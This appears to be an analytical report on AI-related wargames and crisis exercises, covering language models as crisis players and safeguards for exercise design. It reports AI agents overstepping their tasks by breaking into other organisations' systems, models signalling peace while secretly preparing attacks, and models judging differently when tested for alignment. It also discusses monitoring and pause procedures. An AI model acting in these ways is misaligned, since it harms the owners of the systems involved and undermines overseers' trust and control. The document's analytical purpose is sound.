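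RAND's players had therefore worried about the right general kind of event, AI agents acting on other people's systems without orders. The Hugging Face break-in came a little over a year after the first runs, within the 12 to 18 months that RAND's scenarios normally look ahead. This does not count as a successful forecast, because the designers chose the event in the exercise and RAND had said it was not making predictions.

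The players anticipated the problem of attribution better. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during safety tests run by another organisation, and that two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Condon reports a claim by Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. As the players expected, victims struggled to tell what had happened and the government depended on the companies for information. But the players had imagined choosing between China, terrorists and a machine, whereas in 2026 the practical question was which company's agents were responsible, and sometimes only that company knew. The record includes only cases that somebody found and chose to disclose.

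The agents' motives were easier to understand than those of the AI in the scenario. Robot Insurgency's players wanted a psychological analysis of an AI that would not communicate. In the September incident and on the federal websites, the agents were doing tasks people had given them and went too far. OpenAI also had the systems and records to investigate.

President Trump and President Xi agreed in the same week as the pause announcement to share information on AI dangers. Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. Washington was thus both cooperating and competing with China, which is possible when incidents are small. RAND's players may still be right that an attack with many deaths would force it to choose between the two.

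Robot Insurgency's biggest omission is the early stage of a crisis, which is where the 2026 incidents took place. None of them seems to have killed anyone, and the first decision fell to a company, which had to judge whether a model's visit to a chatbot justified stopping all work on its best systems. Players of Robot Insurgency never face that question because the game opens with 26 people dead. Crimson Contagion had the same weakness because it started on day 47 of its pandemic scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation came closer to covering the early stage by starting with ambiguous signs from an AI lab.

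Stopping the systems was also much easier than RAND's players feared, at least on 20 September, because OpenAI owned the machines. In July, staff apparently had less warning. OpenAI told Axios that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Under its revised procedure, staff who get an alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. None of this would help with agents running on many other people's computers, which was the problem RAND's players faced.

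Two of the RAND groups discussed public panic after an attack, and the companies were planning for a revolt after a catastrophe. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces an online panic that September to the resignation post of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. Through it, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher.

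In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules. Most of them dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the company's own exercises had already shown that the rules were out of date.

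## Games of international escalation with human and machine players

Nobody played China in RAND's Robot Insurgency, so the committee could only guess how Beijing would react. The Hoover Institution's wargaming programme runs a Taiwan crisis game in which players must decide what to let an AI system do. Researchers have also run this game with language models and compared their choices with those of human experts. If the models' choices matched the experts', a sponsor could repeat a crisis hundreds of times without taking up officials' time.

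### Who gives the order to fire

In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a game he joined in Washington in the autumn of 2025. The players, a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists, acted as the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission and advised President Xi. In the scenario, the United States had announced new missiles for Taiwan, both navies were exercising nearby, and a Chinese militia boat had fired on an American helicopter. A Chinese naval commander then asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region, tell friend from foe and return fire faster than a person could. The hub had been 95 per cent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat.

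Keating's group switched the hub on but kept a "human in the loop", so people had to give the final order to fire. A few days later the hub malfunctioned, opened fire on an American vessel and killed some of those aboard. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Washington was close to a formal alliance with the island. According to Keating, every group kept a human in the loop, regardless of the assurances it had about the system or how dangerous the crisis became.

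That caution was reasonable. If 95 per cent accuracy meant that each judgement had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, a hub that made twenty judgements would get at least one wrong about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the game, in which 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds formed 48 teams, each acting as the US National Security Council. A carrier group faces a swarm of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the president wants advice on when the crews may fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told teams, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or badly trained. By the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's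 advice. It has misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and China wants either to escalate or to keep things as they are.

China's attitude affected what the experts chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no measurable difference. This fits Keating's observation, although with about a dozen teams for each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The players may also have discounted the reliability figures because they expected a new AI weapon introduced at the start of a wargame to go wrong.

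The misfire in the American version was scripted, and the one in Keating's session apparently was too, since the hub fired even though the players had insisted on giving the order themselves. The game therefore can't show whether keeping a human in the loop prevents accidents. It is better suited to studying what governments do after a machine has killed someone and the other side can't be sure it was an accident.

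### A false report in 2026

A real case in the spring of 2026 went wrong at a different point, in the intelligence reporting. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays CNN's account of an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

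Biddle's title is his own judgement, since Beijing might have answered an interception with only a protest. The case still shows a gap in the precaution that Hoover's players relied on. People supervised the model and would have given the order to board, but they believed something false, and a rule about who fires doesn't help with that. Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, similarly told Keating that an adversary could contaminate the data that AI systems use, and leaders could then make a quick decision on bad intelligence without handing control to a machine.

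### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues gave the American version of the game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A single model simulated the discussion of a team of six players, whose backgrounds came from the human players' survey answers, and chose the team's actions. For each set-up the researchers simulated 80 games, ten for each of the eight combinations of weapon, crew and Chinese attitude. The models never played against the people, but both got the same briefing and chose from the same 21 actions.

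| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts, out of 21 | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first (%) | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100 | 86 |

The first column counts the actions for which the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the model and the experts. This doesn't establish agreement, because a sample of 48 human teams may be too small to reveal real differences. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the highest count, yet it was more inclined than GPT-4 and GPT-4o to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined than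 the experts to use the AI weapon, but only for targeting.

The models' behaviour sometimes depended on details that shouldn't matter much. The president's orders put the lives of American service members first, then the safety of the carrier group, then avoiding escalation. Adding these orders to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, perhaps because it gave the first priority so much weight. Asking for a longer simulated discussion made the models' choices more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the humans.

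The simulated players' discussions were poor. Players made short statements, seldom disagreed and hardly responded to each other, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players must argue their way to an agreement didn't change this. Kertzer's experiments found that human groups don't reliably correct their members' biases either, so real argument might not have led to better choices. But a team that always agrees produces no losing arguments, which are valuable to a game's sponsor. Averch and Lavin had put a staff member in each team's room to write them down.

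A team's choices also did not change significantly when the researchers described every member as a strict pacifist or every member as an aggressive sociopath.

That last result may depend on the method, because Lamparth and colleagues asked one model to write six people at once. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes open-ended wargaming software that the CIA tested with In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In an April 2025 game, six human players each had an AI assistant. GPT-4o played the assistants as separate agents, with names such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician. The Aggressor offered detailed military options, and the Tactician steered a question about Ukraine towards immediate problems without being told to. Model size also mattered. Mistral 7B, a small model that the team tested earlier,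 kept drifting towards negotiation whatever character it had, and GPT-3.5 did so less.

### Nuclear use in 95 per cent of games

By 2024, the usual worry about machine players was that they escalate. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises an experiment in which five models ran simulated countries. All five escalated, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The least predictable and most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer.

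*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a smaller experiment with the opposite result. A human council and an AI council each handled a crisis over Taiwan. The humans signalled aggressively early on and China backed down, while the AI council was more measured and China invaded. Two games can't establish which approach works, but they show that restraint isn't necessarily the more accurate or safer way to play.

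The most alarming result came from stronger models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all, across seven kinds of crisis. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
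3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. The available actions ranged from surrender to thermonuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, which would be 20 of the 21. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

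The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. It looked passive in the open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. So even here, the same model could look passive or aggressive depending on the scenario.

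### What changed when Red had a goal

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but at first did not get it. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims, wrote their moves freely, and avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one of the states, Red, had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

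The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which they argue is full of coercion and deterrence theory and has relatively little about backing down. League and Dawson tentatively suggest that the game's objective matters more than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both the freedom to set goals and the freedom to write moves, so they don't know which difference mattered.

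RAND's mathematicians and social scientists had disagreed in much the same way seventy years earlier, when players used the bomb in the game whose rules rewarded striking first. Payne's game also produced a winner every time, and 86 per cent of games ended in a knockout, whereas a government in a real crisis can accept a draw. But scoring probably doesn't explain all of Payne's result, because the models never made a concession in 21 games and more than 300 turns.

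*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two invented countries compete for a resource called oranium by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Only one has nuclear weapons, and if it launches, it destroys the other and wins. Since the opponent can't retaliate, the armed country's only reasons for restraint are conscience and reputation. A model's choice to launch in this game therefore gives some evidence about its scruples but little about deterrence.

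### ChatGPT as Russia

Most of these studies had models on both sides. In November 2025, the National Security Institute instead had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) describes the game in *Playing the Adversary*. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the game ran for five turns.

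The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, giving Vladimir Putin's regime the most. It also set a penalty for escalation that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

The model was a useful opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, it blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports, staged media footage and started deniable underwater operations. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. The model also made up a legal justification for Russia's presence, and the players had to debate how to answer this baseless but plausible-sounding claim.

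The model was less convincing as Russia. Four outside experts and the attachés judged its behaviour too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never used a private channel between leaders and never did anything out of proportion. Its agencies worked together without delays, corruption or bad information. One expert remarked that people don't always associate the Kremlin with being logical and measured. The model also cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. It offered Poland favourable terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and the gamemaster's check evidently missed the mistake.

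Wolfe traces most of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation, described Putin as an institutional weight without giving him a temperament, and left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A better prompt might fix these things, but the more the designers write the experts' picture of Russia into it, the more the model will just repeat that picture. The experts may be right that Moscow is volatile, but they may also share a Western stereotype of it. The institute ran no human Red team for comparison, so the game can't show whether a person would have done better.

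Set side by side, the games from 2025 and 2026 suggest how much the instructions matter.

| Game | What the model had to aim for | How it moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Specified goals, with a winner every time | Menu | Tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Its own choice | Free text | No war |
| League and Dawson, third version | Settle the dispute on Red's terms | Free text | Nuclear use |
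| Wolfe | Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Free text | Steady pressure short of war |

The pattern supports League and Dawson's hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the games also used different models, scenarios and opponents. A sponsor who hears that "AI" is reckless or cautious in a crisis should still ask what goals the designers gave the model.

### The case for many cheap runs

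Supporters of machine players point to a real weakness of human games. League and Dawson note that players, umpires and rules vary between sessions, that people in a game are more eager to act than real governments, and that no budget could pay for enough human sessions to separate these influences. Schneider's International Crisis Wargame needed 580 people to vary one feature of one crisis.

Researchers can change one variable in a game with model players and keep everything else the same. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) describes a maritime crisis modelled on the disputes between Turkey and Greece, run once in English and once in Turkish, with the same objectives and instructions. The oranium game also varies only the language, and each model faces the same history of play up to the tenth round. This isn't possible with human players, because Turkish speakers and English speakers differ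 in much more than language. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that refusing to use AI for analysis would also be a risk, since it would leave strategists with narrower evidence and smaller samples.

This argument is weak because repetition removes only random error. Suppose 40 per cent of real cabinets would strike in some crisis, but a model strikes 60 per cent of the time. Ten runs might give any figure from 30 to 90 per cent. Ten thousand runs would give almost exactly 60 per cent, which is still 20 points too high. Runs of the same model also share its training, so a thousand runs are more like repeated decisions by one cabinet than decisions by a thousand different cabinets.

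Cheap runs are more defensible when the purpose is to find possibilities, because an unlikely course of events that turns up once in a thousand runs is still worth a planner's attention if it survives checking. In Snow Globe's April game, three-quarters of those who answered a survey said that their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. (Three-quarters of six people would be four and a half, so probably only four answered.)

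### Does a model play a state better than a person does?

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, thinks models will never do this well. Human players have grudges and preferences, forget things, and care about survival, and she argues that these traits make a game resemble a real conflict. A model draws on far more information than any official could remember. She also doubts that a model can keep a secret, and takes the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that models don't understand why people play games.

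Her last argument is the weakest, since human players bend rules too. But the point about knowledge is good, and an essay in War on the Rocks makes it more generally, describing the data that wargames generate as "fundamentally, human data". Historians read the SIGMA reports to see how American officials thought, and a transcript generated by a language model doesn't record any official's thinking.

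A model may also behave differently because it can tell that the crisis is not real. While preparing the oranium game, the researchers found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to say whether to launch when asked directly, but all nine engaged when the question was posed as a move in an academic game. People may decide differently in games too, as Jones suspected. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports a further problem with models, that their judgments about war change when their alignment is being tested, so a model that seems cautious in a test may not be cautious in use.

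Human players are also an uncertain standard for judging models. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game came from many countries but leaned towards an American perspective, and they played American officials, which is a fairly easy case for human players. Nobody checked whether their decisions would have predicted those of a real council. The choice of who plays a foreign government is often between a model and whoever is available, as Sentinel found with China.

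A fair test would repeat Green's experiments on real disputes, with models as the players. Snow Globe connects to a database of 496 historical crises that could supply the cases. But a model's training data probably includes how the Cuban missile crisis ended, while Green could pick conflicts that his students had never heard of. *The Shibboleth Effect* uses invented names and places to keep models from recalling real conflicts, though a model trained on a great deal of history may still recognize a thinly disguised one. None of the researchers mentioned here reports having run such a test.

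On present evidence, a model is a worse stand-in than a well-chosen person for a particular leader or a divided cabinet. It may be no worse than an amateur for a state's general strategy, and it is easier to obtain. A model can play an AI system more faithfully than any person can. Keating mentions that the general commanding American forces in South Korea consults ChatGPT on command decisions. In a game that gave each cabinet an AI adviser, the model would be playing itself, and the game could reproduce the mistake about the Chinese ship. League and Dawson want models in wargames partly for this reason.

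### A line between Washington and Beijing

Scenarios about AI and the two powers also need updating to reflect recent diplomacy. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but wrote "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Axios reported that a wider dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the two leaders met.

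All four groups in Robot Insurgency had asked for something like this. A scenario set after September 2026 is now out of date if it gives neither capital a dedicated way to talk about an AI accident. If Hoover's game included one, a Chinese team whose hub had just killed Americans would have to decide whether to call, and how much to admit about the fault in a weapon it still depended on. The American team would have to decide whether to believe the call.

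Older games give reasons not to make the channel too effective in an exercise. In Proud Prophet, both sides explained themselves over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Keating recalls the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo in 1962 when he couldn't reach Moscow. A line between capitals would not have helped him, and it would be too slow to stop a system that fires within seconds. The announced wording also doesn't specify whether an "incident" means a runaway agent from a company's laboratory, a military misfire, or both, and players could reasonably disagree about that during a crisis.

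Payne's game already includes the situation the channel is meant for, an accidental escalation that looks deliberate to the other side. Adding the channel to half the runs would show whether models use it and whether they use it honestly. Honest use is doubtful, given how often their public signals did not match their private actions.

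## Safeguards for designing and using AI exercises

An organiser can give half the groups in a game a US–China communication channel and the other half none, which helps avoid mistaking one group's story for a finding. Practitioners have proposed many other safeguards, usually after watching a game go wrong. Most of these proposals are based on experience rather than tests, and all have drawbacks.

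### The game around the game

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin, a researcher at the US Naval War College, warns game directors about their superiors, senior players and sponsors. He compares these people to the witches in *Macbeth* because a director who gives in to them may come to a bad end. He once watched a senior officer and the sponsor's representative change a major game halfway through, over the director's objections, which made it impossible to compare what players did before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, and the director lacked the skill and nerve to stop him.

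Some of this is misplaced confidence, since senior people often haven't designed a game for years. Conflict of interest is harder to deal with. Downes-Martin borrows three warning signs from research on scientific fraud. The people who committed fraud thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody in their field expected an experiment to come out the same way twice. All three can apply to AI exercises. Organisers often have firm views about AI takeover, their next grant may depend on attracting attention, and free-form games never repeat exactly. Outsiders therefore need a way to check the work, though these conditions don't show that anyone has cheated.

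Downes-Martin's *How an Opponent Wargames* uses "outer game" to mean the contest in which everyone with a stake in a decision tries to influence it through the design, play or reporting of a game. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reports a possible case in *Defense Analysis* (2023). Officials at a military command described a game run by an aerospace contractor, which they suspected of promoting systems it sold. Rubel's *Wargaming for Innovation* (2019) says that providers also hope to please the sponsor enough to be hired for a whole series of games. An AI company that ran a game about a public backlash and then briefed Congress on the results would raise similar doubts.

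In October 2017 the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, asked a group of experienced wargamers to study the validity and usefulness of wargaming. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* that the most dangerous game is one that looks sound but leads a capable official into a mistake. Half the group therefore worked out how they would deliberately deceive a sponsor. They would state the objective so broadly that it hid the result they wanted, choose a clock speed or number of turns that favoured that result, leave out rival options, and put advocates of the concept being tested on the adjudicating staff.

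An honest designer can do any of these things by accident, so the list can serve as a checklist. In an AI exercise, the speed of AI progress and the number of turns largely determine whether a pause can work, so the designer should justify both in writing.

The group's definition of a valid game is less useful, because it requires the sponsor to accept the game as valid. By that standard, Tojo could have made the Japanese mock cabinet's 1941 game invalid by dismissing it. Downes-Martin's own paper in the same report treats acceptance as part of a game's usefulness, which makes more sense. The group also advises designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with what the sponsor already believes, without letting those beliefs drive the design. That is hard in an AI exercise, where a belief about how fast AI will improve can determine most of the design.

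### Eight safeguards

The working group proposed 29 countermeasures but reported no tests of any of them. The table covers eight safeguards, most of which appear on the group's list in some form. "No test reported" means that neither the group nor GAO reports a test of that safeguard.

| Safeguard | A failure it answers | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A written purpose before play | In 2002 Joint Forces Command promised free play, then defended its constraints as normal for an experiment | Downes-Martin's experience as a director |
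| An independent Red | In the same game, Red's chief of staff took orders from the exercise director | Green's role-players forecast better when they faced each other, but he did not test independence from a sponsor |
| A log of rulings | Accounts still conflict over what the umpire ruled in the Midway game | No test reported |
| Recorded minority views | A 1964 report to President Johnson's advisers left out the intelligence officers' dissent | No test reported |
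| Several groups on one scenario | Each SIGMA game had a single set of players | In Green's experiments, the most common answer across groups was right more often than a single group's |
| Varied starting conditions | Dark Winter used one disputed rate of infection | A CDC model found that the rate mattered more than any other variable |
| Published data | The public waited about a decade for the final report on Millennium Challenge | No test reported |
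| A named official who must answer | Most of Crimson Contagion's remedies were still recommendations when COVID-19 arrived | Slight, from GAO's follow-up of its own advice |

To establish the purpose, Downes-Martin asks the sponsor in person what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they are due to leave their post. The interview takes about an hour, and the sponsor then signs or corrects a one-to-three-page paper. He insists on meeting sponsors because one sponsor's staff once briefed him on the top priority and the sponsor flatly contradicted them.

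Organisers should keep asking why a sponsor wants an exercise, even though the answers may lose them the commission. Suppose an AI company's chief executive requests a takeover exercise to learn whether staff would shut down a model that customers rely on. If she doesn't know because the security and sales departments both claim the authority to decide, an afternoon with those two departments would be enough. Organisers should also state in the exercise's purpose which result would count against the sponsor's plan. If no result would, they should call the event a demonstration.

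An independent Red team needs its own leader and orders, and the right to add objections to the report. GAO found that the Pentagon struggles to find qualified people to play adversaries, and an AI exercise may need players for both Beijing and the AI. Independent players can also have an agenda, as Zenko thought Van Riper did, so the working group suggests putting an outside monitor with each team.

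The group would let sponsors play Red but never Blue, and would keep them out of adjudication. In Proud Prophet, by contrast, Weinberger in effect led Blue, and he may have learned more than most sponsors do. The rule makes sense when the report is meant to persuade others, because a sponsor who plays Blue has a reason to win. When the purpose is to teach the sponsor, playing Blue may be the best way to do it.

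A log of rulings should record what a player tried, what the staff decided, who decided it and why. In a takeover game, it should also record whether an AI's move succeeded because the player had a workable plan or because the staff assumed a superintelligence would find a way. Downes-Martin and colleagues note that reports sometimes credit players with findings they never produced, and a log would let a reader catch this. Keeping the log takes an extra person and slows play. When a superior orders a change during the game, Downes-Martin advises the director to explain the damage it would do, comply if the order stands, and record who gave it.

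To preserve minority views, each player can write down a recommendation before and after the discussion. If seven out of ten privately doubt a plan that the group then adopts unanimously, the organiser has some evidence of groupthink. Dissent should go on the first page of the report, because sponsors rarely read all of it. However, colleagues in a group of ten can easily guess who wrote what, so some players will hold back.

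Merle Robinson, a member of the working group, estimated that its checklists and peer reviews would add about 20 per cent to the time and cost of developing a game. Most awards from the Pentagon's wargaming fund are between $200,000 and $500,000. If development took up the whole award, the safeguards would add $40,000 to $100,000.

### A loss-of-control exercise in four versions

An organiser could vary the starting conditions between groups. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, all four groups learned in the second turn that rogue AI agents were to blame, and none had the private channel to Beijing that they all wanted, so the exercise can't show how much either condition mattered.

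A redesigned exercise could vary both the intelligence about who was responsible and the speed of communication with Beijing. In the second turn, half the groups would read that intelligence agencies are confident the AI agents acted alone. The other half would read that the agencies are split over whether the agents went rogue or China ran an operation made to look as if they had. Half the groups in each set would have a working line to Beijing for AI incidents, like the one announced in September 2026. For the rest, technicians would have shut the line down because the agents might have compromised it, and messages through embassies would take a day. With four groups for each combination, the exercise would need sixteen groups.

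1. Before inviting anyone, the organisers write down the result they will count, such as whether a group advises the president to send Beijing technical data about the agents at once.
2. They draw lots to decide which group gets which version.
3. After the second briefing, each player writes a private recommendation. The group then debates and signs a memo, and the organisers record the result.
4. Only then does the memo go to a live team playing Beijing, which replies as it sees fit.

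Schneider's nuclear wargame did without a live opponent so that its 115 teams faced the same situation. In this exercise, the groups sign the memo before the exchange with Beijing, so they stay comparable until then, and the organisers can use the exchange to look for possibilities nobody had listed.

Suppose seven of the eight groups with a working line send the data, but only three of the eight without one do. Even a difference this large could arise by chance. If the line made no difference and the same ten groups would have sent the data anyway, drawing lots would still put at least seven of them among the groups with a line in 476 of 8,008 cases, or about 6 per cent. A split of eight to three would happen by chance only 1.3 per cent of the time. Each of these comparisons uses all sixteen groups, so varying attribution as well requires no extra players.

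Sixteen groups are too few to show whether the line matters more when the culprit is uncertain. That question requires comparing sets of four groups, and even a result seen in all four groups of one set but only one of the other would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

With ten players each, the groups would use 320 hours of players' time, plus the Beijing teams' time. RAND has already run its scenarios far more than sixteen times in total, so running one scenario sixteen times is feasible, though other scenarios would have to wait.

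Organisers could also vary how far the agents have spread before play starts, but this would double the number of groups. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that designers tend to drift towards the worst case, such as China always winning. It recommends using language models to write many low-cost variants. One of its three authors works for the AI company Scale AI and so has an interest in the idea, but varying the opening is good advice whether a person or a model writes the variants.

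### What four out of four allows

Even if all four groups that got one version give the same advice, fewer than half of all such groups might give it. If a share *p* of all such groups would give that advice, the chance that four independent groups all do so is *p*⁴. This chance is at least 5 per cent only if *p* is at least 0.05 to the power 1/4, or about 0.47, which is the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound.

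| Groups, all giving the same response | Lower bound on how common the response is (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 47 |
| 10 | 74 |
| 16 | 83 |
| 43 | 93 |

The same arithmetic applies when something doesn't happen in any of the exercises. If none of four groups thinks of calling Beijing, up to 53 per cent of such groups might still think of it.

In Intelligence Rising, no team in 43 games delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern. The calculation in the last row doesn't quite fit this result, because it assumes that every game offered that choice and that the games were independent. Not every team was explicitly offered the option to delay, and the same three facilitators ran all 43 games under broadly the same rules, with players who mostly came by word of mouth.

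If a facilitator's manner entirely determined whether teams deployed, the 43 games would amount to three observations and the bound would fall to 37 per cent. If the scenario determined it, there would be one observation and a bound of 5 per cent. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Survey researchers estimate the effective number of observations as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of games, *m* is the number per facilitator and *ρ* measures how alike one facilitator's games are, from 0 to 1. With about 14 games each and a *ρ* of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, 43 games are worth about 12 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 78 per cent.

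Choosing whom to invite creates the same problem. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that American players, from undergraduates to senior officials, tend to open by gathering intelligence, trying covert operations and playing for time. Some foreign groups were more aggressive, and South American officers were more likely than NATO players to attack nuclear forces early. If forty American groups agree, they may therefore be showing an American habit. More runs would not fix that, because the bound applies to groups like the ones invited, not to a real cabinet.

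An organiser can have every facilitator run every version equally often, and ask a second institution to run half the groups with its own invitations and scenario wording. Involving a second institution means giving up some control over the project. Peter Perla, a wargame analyst in the Military Operations Research Society group, adds that when a result keeps recurring, someone still has to check whether its cause exists outside the game.

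### The games people remember

Using the many historical games to get around small samples can mislead, because people tend to remember the games that proved right. Suppose governments play 100 games about possible crises, and 20 resemble later events. If historians write about half of these and one in twenty of the others, readers will hear of ten successes and four failures. Games will seem to be right 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

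Lists of wargaming's successes are common. In the report by Downes-Martin and colleagues, John Hanley credits games with anticipating the outcome of the Russo-Japanese War, the Tet offensive in Vietnam, and factors that shaped the Soviet response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which his group had gamed in February 1990. He names details that earlier games missed, such as kamikaze attacks, but doesn't count the games that were misleading. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more American wargaming about AI, credits games with Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 and America's victory at Midway, a battle the Japanese navy had also gamed.

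A German game of 1927 is another example. According to Downes-Martin, its participants included seventeen fairly junior officers who finished the Second World War as six generals, ten field marshals and a grand admiral. Their later ranks don't show that gaming produces great commanders, because the ministry had selected them for the game and Germany lost the war.

Scandal can also make a game memorable. Millennium Challenge is famous partly because Van Riper protested, while people seldom write books about a game that confirmed its sponsor's plan without controversy. The record therefore probably exaggerates both how often games correctly predict events and how often commanders rig them.

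AI exercises will have the same problem. They have already ended in pauses, takeovers and world wars, so whatever happens, somebody will be able to cite a game as a successful prediction. Organisers could prevent this by publicly registering each game and its question before play, so that later readers can also count the games that didn't match events.

The Pentagon has no such list even for internal use. GAO found that most sponsors did not have to upload anything to the Pentagon's wargame repository, that some officials had never heard of it, and that others thought it had closed. Registering an open exercise takes very little effort, but governments and companies would have to reveal what they are worried about.

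### Publication and its price

Schneider published the full design and data of her nuclear wargame so that others could repeat it. Publishing this much is harder when officials play their own government. She thinks game reports became more polished partly because players' candid remarks in older reports later embarrassed them. Players may therefore be more guarded if they know everything will be published.

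Publication also helps adversaries. Downes-Martin recommends studying how foreign leaders play wargames, because their reasons for a move reveal their beliefs and habits. He assumes that foreign governments study American games too. A transcript of American officials deciding whether to believe a call from Beijing would be valuable to the Chinese government.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the scenario, counts, anonymous recommendations and log of rulings soon after play, and to keep the transcript closed for some years. The US Marine Corps has promised unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days. The main risk is that whoever decides what to withhold will also withhold material that is merely embarrassing, so an outside reviewer should see the full record.

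### Who has to reply

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that British governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it. Within six months, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024), they would also publish a plan stating which body will take each step. RAND started Robot Insurgency without a government commission, so no office has a comparable duty to respond to its findings. Before recruiting players, organisers of AI exercises could ask for a named person who will respond to the findings. In a company, that should be someone with the authority to stop a training run.

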